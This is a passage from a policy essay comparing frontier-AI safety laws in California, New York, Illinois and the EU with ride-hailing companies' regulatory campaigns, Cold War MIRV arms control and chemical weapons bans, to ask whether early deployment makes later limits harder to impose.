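| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
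| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

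The two laws took their central duty from safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. They also spare companies much of the legal risk they would have faced under SB 1047. Under that bill, which was vetoed, a developer could have faced legal action for releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own safety policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its policy, but the developer writes the policy and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

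The fines shrank even more. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have brought a fine of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Under SB 53, developers must now publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, as SB 1047 would have done. These rules make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, which would violate SB 53. OpenAI denied this, saying its framework didn't require those safeguards in that case.

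New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text close to California's and cut the fines by 90%. The final version kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

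The negotiation shows that a large state's law can lead another state to loosen stricter rules as well as tighten weaker ones. Once California had a law that the companies could accept, they could ask New York to match it, and Hochul could present the change as avoiding conflicting rules. In a 1996 survey that Millimet describes, Engel found the same preference for matching rules among environmental regulators, who on average strongly agreed that their standards should be about as strict as their neighbours'.

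Illinois then went further than either with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It follows the same general design but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028, and the other provisions take effect at the start of 2027.

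### Washington against the states

While the states were copying one another, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome, and asked for a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws. He argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win the international competition in AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

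An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and by late 2026 neither had stopped the states' frontier laws. SB 53 was in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois had also passed a stricter law despite the threat.

The best practical argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with fifty state rules. This kind of cost has been measured for petrol. The Clean Air Act lets states require their own cleaner fuels, and refiners ended up making more than 45 blends. When a state switched from its neighbours' fuel to a unique one, wholesale prices rose by at least 14%, according to a study that Millimet cites. But an AI company can publish one safety framework for every state, whereas a refinery has to make each blend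 separately. As long as state AI laws stay as similar as they are now, complying with a second or third adds little to the company's costs. The argument would be stronger if states began to require different technical safeguards.

National rules also make sense when harm crosses borders, as the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack would. In Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp's simulation of power-station pollution, a uniform national policy came within 0.2% of the best possible result for society, but when each state considered only its own interests, the result was 31.5% worse. The uniform policy in their model was a well-chosen limit, so a federal law that overrides state rules without replacing them would get none of this benefit.

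The carmakers' history suggests that the campaign against state AI laws could lead to stricter ones. Companies that had fought regulation in 1965 accepted a national standard because states were already acting. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of New York's law while calling for a federal standard. If Congress used the state laws as a minimum, the result would be a California effect. If it used them as a maximum, or chose something weaker, the federal standard would have the same effect nationally as "no more stringent" laws have in a single state.

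### Europe's delay

The European Union began with the most ambitious law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers everyday uses as well as frontier models. The rules for "high-risk" systems apply, for example, to AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and let people oversee them.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act. A spokesman for the European Commission ruled it out. Four months later the Commission itself proposed a delay, as part of a package meant to make European business more competitive. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which was another good reason for a delay.

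The omnibus package, which also banned AI nudification tools, became law in 2026. It delayed most rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery by a year, to August 2028.

It is unclear how much competition between governments contributed to the delay. The Commission first proposed tying the delay to the completion of the missing standards, with final deadlines, which is consistent with a concern about standards alone. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, to give companies certainty. But the wider package grew out of fears that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and the delay helps companies that want to launch sooner as well as giving standards bodies more time. The evidence supports a role for competition between governments, but it doesn't show that any particular product released without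 safety limits caused the delay.

Europe delayed its rules for ordinary uses of AI but kept the ones closest to the American state laws. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and those with the most capable models have extra ones, including risk assessment and incident reporting. These rules took full effect in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, far more than any American state could impose for a single violation.

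### How far up the state laws have gone

American state laws on AI have so far mostly become stricter since the veto of SB 1047, as states have restored parts of the bill one at a time. California brought back the published safety plans and employee protections, New York adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois added the audits. Each legislature could point to a law that had passed without driving the industry away, so once one state had adopted a measure, it was easier for the next to propose it.

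The provisions that could stop a release have not returned. No state requires companies to be able to shut down their models, or holds them liable for releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and most of the leading developers had a framework before any state required one. The laws therefore mostly require what industry already accepted. The Illinois audits are the main exception, because a company can no longer be the only judge of whether it has kept its promises.

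It is also too early to call this a ratchet. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two laws have yet to take effect. Repealing them one by one would be slow, but Congress could override all three with a single vote, and the House tried to block such laws before any of the three existed. The pollution records suggest that a state could also weaken its rules less visibly, by keeping its law but no longer looking for violations. With so few large developers to watch, neglecting even one report would matter.

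## Ride-hailing companies that launched before they were legal

Uber and Lyft, whose phone apps connect passengers with people driving their own cars, launched in American cities that regulated taxis strictly but had no rules for apps. They gained millions of riders and drivers before most governments had decided whether to allow them. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that early users and suppliers make later limits harder to impose. If so, the effect should be visible in the history of ride-hailing.

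### A business plan that needs a new law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that enter a business intending to get the law changed, whereas ordinary corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal. Uber launched before the law changed, often arguing that taxi laws didn't apply to it, and sometimes cut fares so far that it lost money on each ride. It aimed to become "too big to ban" before regulators acted.

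Uber then used its customers to lobby officials. In 2012 the council in Washington, D.C., proposed a minimum fare and a quota of wheelchair-accessible cars. Uber's customers sent the council 50,000 emails in 24 hours, according to The New York Review of Books. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company gave its users the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds wrote to him, Uber hired lobbyists, and the state's transport secretary soon told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

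In a draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) set out the conditions that favour this strategy. The company must be able to add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to both rich and ordinary people. The strategy works best against city and state governments, and where the penalty is a fine rather than prison. Napster, a music-sharing service, had a huge following but went bankrupt because it was fighting national copyright law in federal court, where judges don't need users' votes.

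### Fingerprints in Austin

Uber and Lyft launched in Austin, Texas, in 2014, before the city had legalised their service. In December 2015 the city council required drivers to pass fingerprint-based criminal checks. The companies financed a petition to replace the rule, and more than 25,000 certified signatures forced a public vote (JD Supra, 2016). It was the first such vote in a major American city, according to Fortune (2016), and other cities were considering similar checks.

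The companies spent $9 million on the campaign, according to the Associated Press's *Austin voters keep fingerprinting for Uber, Lyft drivers*. They lost the vote on 7 May 2016 by 56% to 44%, with a turnout of about 17% (KUT News' *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016)). They left Austin two days later.

Smaller companies, including a local non-profit called RideAustin, fingerprinted their drivers and took over much of the market. Uber already operated under fingerprint rules in New York and Houston, so it could evidently have done the same in Austin. It had more to lose if other cities followed Austin's example.

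On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that gave the state of Texas sole control over ride-hailing and did not require drivers to be fingerprinted. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day. Austin can't restore its fingerprinting rule without the state legislature's consent, so the rule was much easier to remove than it would be to bring back.

The companies' size helped them here. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) reports that ride-hailing companies seeking legal status nearly always bypassed city governments and went to the states, and that Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. But Texas legislators had also overridden Denton's ban on fracking in 2015, without pressure from app users, so their general dislike of local rules might have been enough to make them override Austin's.

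### The cap that New York refused and then passed

In the summer of 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing companies to 1% a year, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017). Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always predicted a 25-minute wait and linked to a petition. It offered free rides to people going to protest at City Hall, and its supporters sent more than 20,000 emails in five days. In Uber's television advertisements, drivers said the work had rescued them from unemployment and debt. The mayor lacked the votes on the city council and withdrew the plan.

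Three years later the council passed a cap easily. The table is based on WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles*, except for the number of cars working for the apps, which comes from Courthouse News.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars working for ride-hailing apps | 12,600 | Over 80,000 |
| All for-hire vehicles except yellow taxis | 63,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Proposed limit | 1% growth a year | No new licences for a year, with some exceptions |
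| Governor Andrew Cuomo | Opposed it | Did not oppose it |
| Uber's campaign | Attacked the mayor personally | Argued that a cap would hurt minority neighbourhoods |
| Result | Withdrawn before a vote | Passed by 39 votes to 6 |

The larger fleet changed the minds of some influential opponents of the first cap. Bruce Schaller, the city's leading expert on ride-hailing, pointed out that there had been only 15,000 app cars when he opposed it, according to Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018). Corey Johnson, the council's speaker, said he had been wrong to oppose it in 2015.

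The drivers Uber had recruited also changed sides and began to support limits on its growth. In 2015 they had appeared in Uber's advertisements, but by 2018 many were struggling to earn a living, and Johnson said that Uber's own drivers supported the new laws. A freeze on new licences protected them from further competition, which mattered to them because they had bought cars for the work and could not easily leave.

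The fleet wasn't the only cause of the cap. In the year beginning in late 2017, eight taxi and for-hire drivers killed themselves, and Johnson cited the deaths as a reason to act. Uber had also lost goodwill through complaints about discrimination and a boycott in January 2017, when people accused it of profiting from a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's refugee ban. Uber fought less hard the second time. A smaller Uber with the same scandals might also have faced a cap, but Schaller's reasoning suggests the case for one would have been weaker.

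The two caps also differed greatly in size. Growth of 1% a year from 2015 would have allowed about 13,000 app cars by 2018, whereas the council accepted the 80,000 already there. Returning to the 2015 level would have put tens of thousands of people out of work, many of them with car loans. Uber's growth therefore made the original limit much harder to impose and a looser one much easier to pass. The freeze also set off a rush to register cars in the two weeks before it began. The number of cars in use rose by about 11% over the following six months, compared with the six months before, according to *An Earnings Standard for New York City's Independent Contractor App-dispatched FHV Drivers* (Parrott, 2019).

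In August 2019, the city extended the freeze for the first time, by another year, as the New York Taxi Workers Alliance's *TLC Votes YES to Extend Vehicle Cap!* reports.

### What three years cost

Drivers bore much of the cost. To keep passengers' waits short, the companies needed many idle cars nearby, but idle drivers earned nothing. Parrott estimated that the median app driver made $13.70 an hour after expenses in October 2017. The city introduced a minimum of $17.22 in February 2019, a difference of about $7,000 a year for someone working 2,000 hours. The delay to the cap explains only part of that gap, because the companies had also been paying less per trip, and the mayor's 2015 plan would not have set a minimum wage.

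The new minimum gave the companies a reason to keep fewer idle cars. The city calculates a payment for the distance and time of each trip, then divides it by the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger. A driver earns at least $23 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles if that share is 58%, but about $19 if it is 70%. A company with busier drivers can therefore pay less per trip while its drivers earn as much per hour. For the first year, the city used the industry average of 58% for every company.

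The rule turned out to be affordable. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) analysed 500 million trips in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* and found that drivers' pay rose by about 9% in the first year, while fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no such rule.

The effect on traffic is harder to isolate. Average weekday speeds in Midtown Manhattan fell from 6.1 miles per hour in November 2010 to 4.3 in November 2018, adding about four minutes to each mile. These figures come from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019), which calls for-hire cars an important cause but not the only one. Much of that period also came before the first cap failed.

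A cap in 2015 might have prevented only part of the apps' growth. The number of app cars grew by about 67,000 in three years, but the total number of for-hire cars grew by only about 37,000. Nearly half the apps' growth therefore seems to have come from cars that already had licences, such as those of local car services, and a limit on new licences alone would not have stopped them from switching to the apps.

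By 2019 a freeze on licences could do little to reduce congestion. The city's model predicted that keeping licences at the August 2018 level would cut the hours app cars spent in central Manhattan during the evening rush by 4%, compared with doing nothing. Limiting the time they drove empty would cut those hours by 21%. The city adopted such a limit in August 2019, but a judge struck it down that December.

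New Yorkers also gained from the delay. Combined taxi and app trips doubled between March 2015 and March 2019, to more than a million a day, and the apps reached neighbourhoods that yellow taxis had rarely served.

### Proposition 22

In California the dispute was whether drivers were employees, who are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance, or independent contractors, who are not. In April 2018 the state's Supreme Court made it much harder to classify workers as contractors. The legislature wrote that ruling into law with Assembly Bill 5, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2019. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors. In August 2020 a judge ordered them to stop, and they threatened to suspend service statewide. They dropped the threat when an appeals court gave them more time.

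Meanwhile, Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies put Proposition 22 on the November ballot to exempt themselves. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times what unions and other opponents spent, and Uber promoted it to riders and drivers through its app. It passed with almost 59% of the vote. Drivers remained contractors but gained some benefits, including a guarantee of 120% of the minimum wage. Unlike New York's minimum, the guarantee covered only time spent on trips, not time spent waiting for a passenger.

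A California judge ruled in 2021 that Proposition 22 violated the state constitution. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024.

Uber's growth clearly made employee status harder to impose. The company had told investors in 2019 that reclassifying its drivers would force it to "fundamentally change our business model", as Parrott notes. It also had the money to fight, and its threat to withdraw mattered only because so many people relied on the service. Some loosening would have happened anyway, since in September 2020 the legislature also exempted many musicians, writers and other freelancers, who had no app they could use to rally customers.

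Unlike those freelancers, the app companies won protection against later changes to the law. The legislature needed only a simple majority to pass Assembly Bill 5, but the companies wrote Proposition 22 so that amending it takes seven-eighths of both houses. Opponents could also go back to the voters, but that would be very expensive. Of the three episodes, this is the clearest example of a downward ratchet.

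In October 2025 Newsom signed a law letting drivers form unions while remaining contractors. As part of the same deal, the state cut the insurance that the companies had to carry against crashes caused by uninsured drivers from $1 million to $300,000 per accident.

### What riders asked for

A company that rallies its customers can't be sure what they will demand. Wen and colleagues studied ride-hailing laws in US states from 2012 to 2019, counting how many of four protections each state required: fingerprint checks, extra insurance, commercial licences and annual vehicle inspections. Ride-hailing was more than four times as likely to become legal where the companies had rallied users, but those states' protections were over 75% stricter. Conventional lobbying was associated with legalisation and weaker protections.

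The companies didn't choose states at random and may have rallied their users where they already faced trouble. The researchers adjusted for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to help predict where Uber would rally its riders, but they do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

The link with stricter rules appeared only where users could edit their messages to legislators, not where they could send only the company's text, which supports the idea that users had their own demands. Uber may have noticed this, as its state campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while it hired more lobbyists.

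Riders therefore helped protect the service more than its freedom from safety rules. They wanted Uber to stay, but a fingerprint check made their own rides safer. The study left out drivers' employment status, where riders' interests were different. In California, riders who feared higher fares had a reason to side with the companies, and drivers would lose out.

### Chatbot users as a lobby

Bradley Tusk, who helped run Uber's 2015 campaign in New York and took part of his fee in shares, doubts that AI companies can repeat it. In Semafor's *Silicon Valley’s go-to fixer on AI’s unfixable problem* (2026), he said people fought for Uber because they loved it and hated taxis. They use ChatGPT more the way they use a phone company, without affection, and AI companies have no unpopular incumbent to campaign against. Uber could also risk breaking the rules because the usual penalty was an impounded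 car, but the developer of a very powerful model might face something much worse.

Tusk sells political advice, so he benefits when companies worry about regulation. He also invests in AI companies, though he does not advise the largest developers. But opinion polls support his claim that AI is unpopular. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* (2026), from the Tusk Ventures newsletter, cites a March survey by the University of Pennsylvania in which 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 42% a negative one. Tusk expects campaign donations and attack advertisements to fail against such strong public feeling.

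People may defend a service more because they depend on it than because they like it. Few people love their phone company, but most would object if a politician cut off their phone. Sherwood News suggests that if ChatGPT becomes an everyday utility, OpenAI could steadily raise prices as Uber did. Users who would pay more rather than leave might also resist a ban.

Chatbots meet several of Barry and Pollman's conditions. Their developers can add users quickly and send them political messages inside the product. But a large following is less useful against a national law. In 2024, TikTok urged its American users to oppose a bill that could lead to a ban, and the House passed it 352 to 65. President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing the resulting law, so TikTok's popularity may still have helped it.

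Most of the AI limits now under discussion would let people keep using chatbots. An independent audit or a test before release is closer to Austin's fingerprint check than to a ban, and ordinary users have little reason to oppose it. They would have a reason to oppose a rule that made the product noticeably slower, more expensive or less likely to answer.

Businesses that build products on an AI model are more like Uber's drivers, because their income depends on the model. They could resist a rule that disrupted it, but New York's drivers show that suppliers may also welcome a limit that keeps newcomers out. Tusk advises AI companies that already meet high standards to ask for laws requiring those standards, since rivals would struggle to comply. Such a law could tighten standards for the whole industry, but it would leave the existing risks in place if it exempted products already on sale,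 as New York exempted the cars already on its streets.

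## Multiple-warhead missiles and poison gas

Texas could overrule Austin on ride-hailing, and California's voters could overrule their legislature, but no authority could impose a limit on the United States and the Soviet Union. Any limit had to be voluntary. They never achieved a lasting ban on missiles that carry several separately aimed nuclear warheads, although nobody has used one in a nuclear attack. Armies used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War, yet almost every country has since agreed to give it up.

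### Several warheads on one missile

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. By the early 1960s engineers could fit several, but these all fell on the same target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus releases one warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next, so the warheads can hit targets far apart.

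The Pentagon said it needed MIRVs to get past Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and a single nuclear-armed interceptor might destroy a whole cluster of warheads. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), defence officials argued that warheads spaced farther apart would get through, preserving America's ability to retaliate and so deter an attack.

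But MIRVs also give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 can destroy only 500 of the enemy's missiles and has none left. If each missile has three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333.

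Real warheads often miss. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, its chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is about 1 − 0.5<sup>(*R*/CEP)²</sup>. If *R* is 300 metres and the CEP is 400 metres, one warhead succeeds 32% of the time and at least one of two succeeds 54% of the time. With a CEP of 250 metres, the figures are 63% and 86%. If two warheads are aimed at each of the 1,000 silos, about 460 silos survive with the larger CEP and about 140 with the smaller.

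Submarines at sea would have survived either attack and could have devastated the attacker, so a first strike would still have been reckless. But fear of a first strike was also dangerous, because a country that expected to lose its missiles might launch them on a radar warning that turned out to be false. In April 1970 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov pointed out that silos might already be empty when enemy warheads arrived, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973).

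### Visible in flight, hidden in the silo

Each country could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, but it could not tell whether a missile in a silo held one warhead or a dozen. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs therefore described a "point of no return", when one side had tested its multiple-warhead missiles enough to trust them. After that, the other side would have to assume that those missiles were in the silos and respond.

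A declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive similarly concluded that verification had to centre on flight tests, because only highly intrusive inspections could verify a ban on deployment alone and the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse them. Witnesses told the House committee that the Soviet Union might evade a test ban by testing a MIRV system with only one of its warheads, or by testing inside clouds of chaff, which confuses radar. The committee wanted additional rules on how both countries conducted launches.

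### An offer that nobody made

The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Days later, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which prevented arms talks from starting that autumn. President Nixon took office in January 1969, and his administration spent most of the year working out its position while the tests continued. In April, Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing, and 113 members of the House sponsored resolutions for one.

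Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, used declassified files to reconstruct the debate inside the American government. Gerard Smith, the head of Nixon's arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no ABM systems. His agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American missile silo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that controlling technology in this way was "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Nixon, who wanted to preserve the American lead, forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet Union.

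In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), each side proposed a ban that suited itself:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had already tested MIRVs and could have stockpiled them legally, while the Soviet Union still needed to test. According to the Stimson Center, a security research organisation, Smith later wrote that cynics might suspect the two sides of secretly cooperating to keep the weapon. Kieninger concludes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, demanded inspections to ensure the Soviet Union would refuse. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* suggest that Nixon also saw inspections as a bargaining chip, as he told his advisers, "If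 you give it away get something for it."

The first ten Minuteman missiles with MIRVs became operational in June 1970. That December an official advisory committee, whose members included the former secretary of state Dean Rusk, told Nixon that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspections. It urged him to offer one quickly, and to propose a temporary standstill in which the Soviet Union stopped testing and the United States limited its deployment. The committee thought existing surveillance would be good enough, and that even an imperfect freeze would hold Soviet MIRVs at a primitive stage. Kissinger (1970) replied that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" and that he doubted their interest was serious.

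### Would Moscow have agreed?

The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. A test ban would have left the United States with a weapon it had already tested and stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. If the agreement had later collapsed, only the United States could have deployed MIRVs at once. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), an analysis of Soviet archives, dates the development of the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs to 1969 and 1970, so the programme was under way when the talks began.

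Kissinger later defended himself along these lines, writing in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the Soviet Union had "ignored our hints" about a ban. William Hyland, one of his closest aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks and thought it had damaged American security. But Hyland doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016).

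An American participant in the talks told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a test ban despite the disadvantage. The American delegation had asked permission to add a ban on production, which would have made its proposal fairer, but the White House refused. But Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the delegation, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the Soviet Union "might or might not" have agreed, and that its leaders never had to decide.

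All these people had reputations to protect, and none could know how the Soviet leadership would have answered an offer it never received. The documents are much clearer about Washington. Two groups of Nixon's advisers told him that a test ban was possible to monitor and in America's interest, but he never offered one without conditions the Soviet Union was likely to reject.

### The Soviet Union catches up

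The SALT I agreements of 1972 restricted ABM systems and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit MIRVs. Kissinger's deputy calculated that the United States could have about 5,900 warheads on its permitted missiles, and the Soviet Union 3,700. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Jared Kaplan gave a similar warning in 2026 about joint limits on only one stage of AI training.

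Once a treaty restricted Soviet ABM systems, the main public argument for MIRVs was much weaker. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate that the United States wouldn't deploy them if there were no ABM systems to penetrate, though it had already been deploying them for almost four years. By 1978, according to a later book from the Stimson Center, MIRVs had added about 5,000 warheads to the American arsenal, for a total of almost 10,000. Military planners had found other uses for MIRVs. Their target list had grown to about 16,000 by 1971, and extra warheads were a cheap way to offset the Soviet Union's larger number of missiles.

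The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in 1974. By 1978–79 it had almost 500 of them, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Imitation was an important motive, but Soviet politics also mattered. Leaders had planned to choose between two rival missile designs but deployed both because each design bureau had powerful patrons.

American officials now feared for their own silos. US intelligence estimated that half the warheads from improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig estimates that by 1991 the Soviet ability to destroy silos had barely reached the level American analysts had assumed a decade earlier. The exaggerated threat helped to justify new American missiles, including the MX, which carried ten warheads.

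As both arsenals grew, the limits under negotiation became looser. In 1974 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 1,000 missiles with MIRVs, which the United States rejected. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the ceiling at 1,200, as Time's *The Detente Dilemma* points out. Negotiators partly solved the counting problem by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries broadly kept to it until 1986.

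This part of the history fits the ratchet argument well. The same ban would have required the United States to stop a test programme in 1969, but by 1979 it would have required both countries to dismantle hundreds of missiles. However, Soviet development began after the first American tests but before the first deployment, so the Soviet Union was responding to a deployment it expected and might have built MIRVs anyway.

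### A ban that never took effect

Potter (1977) argued, against the common view, that a verifiable ban on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) was still possible after their deployment, and later treaties supported his view. From 1987 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of its missiles. START II, which the United States and Russia signed on 3 January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles. Both governments had come to see that a silo holding ten warheads was a tempting target.

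START II's ban on land-based MIRVs would have constrained Russia more than the United States, because Russia had most of its warheads on land while the United States could keep MIRVs on its submarines. The Russian parliament approved the treaty only in 2000, and made it depend on the survival of the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. Missile defences had been the original argument for MIRVs, and they also helped to end the ban.

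New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but let them choose how many to put on each missile. Inspectors could select a missile and count its warheads, a form of inspection that American officials had considered unattainable in 1969. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty limit on MIRVs in either country.

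The United States finished reducing its land-based missiles to one warhead each in 2014, a step that Peterson (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, credits to President Obama. But this was a national policy, and a later president could put warheads back on some of the missiles without breaking any treaty.

### Gas in two world wars

In 1899 many governments, including Germany's, promised not to use shells designed only to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Britain and France soon retaliated with gas. By 1918 gas had caused roughly 1.3 million casualties, including about 90,000 deaths.

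The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let countries make and store them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others also attached reservations under which they would honour the ban only toward other members, and only until an enemy broke it. For these countries the protocol was a conditional promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it but didn't ratify it until 1975.

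Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its death camps. The main powers fighting in Europe had all stockpiled gas but didn't use it against one another's armies.

### Why armies held back

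The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that moral condemnation was central to the restraint on gas. People came to see gas as uniquely uncivilised, so even a small use would have been shocking. This would explain why armies that burned whole cities still avoided it. President Roosevelt called gas inhumane and promised not to use it first, and the United States kept that promise in 1945 against Japanese forces that had little ability to respond in kind.

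But the taboo didn't restrain everyone. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against using gas because they expected Germany to retaliate and doubted that gas would be decisive.

Fear of retaliation is also consistent with the cases where armies did use gas. Ethiopia couldn't retaliate with gas, and China had almost no means of doing so. Germany had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but one of its chemical experts told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies might have it too. Germany may therefore have given up an advantage because it didn't know it was ahead.

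Gas also had limited military value against a prepared enemy. Masks protected most soldiers from the gases of 1915, the wind could change, and an attacker had to cross the ground it had just contaminated. This mattered to the German army, which relied on speed and on hundreds of thousands of horses. Gas could still be very effective against people without protection. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents on Iranian troops in the 1980s, causing tens of thousands of casualties, and killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. In 1991 Iraq had gas but didn't use it against an American-led coalition with protective equipment and nuclear weapons.

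Each explanation covers cases that the others miss. Fear of retaliation and the low military value of gas best explain the restraint between well-armed enemies. Neither explains why countries with nothing to fear from their neighbours later agreed to give up gas entirely. The taboo probably helped bring about those agreements.

### Destroying the stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, ten days after START II was signed. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it allows no reservations to its main text. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

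Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of which belonged to Russia and the United States. International inspectors checked the declarations, watched the destruction and visited civilian chemical plants. Destroying the weapons safely was slow, and both countries missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023.

Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, but finding the ones it hides is much harder. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. But it kept some of its programme secret and went on using chlorine and sarin. The convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

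### Why the outcomes differed

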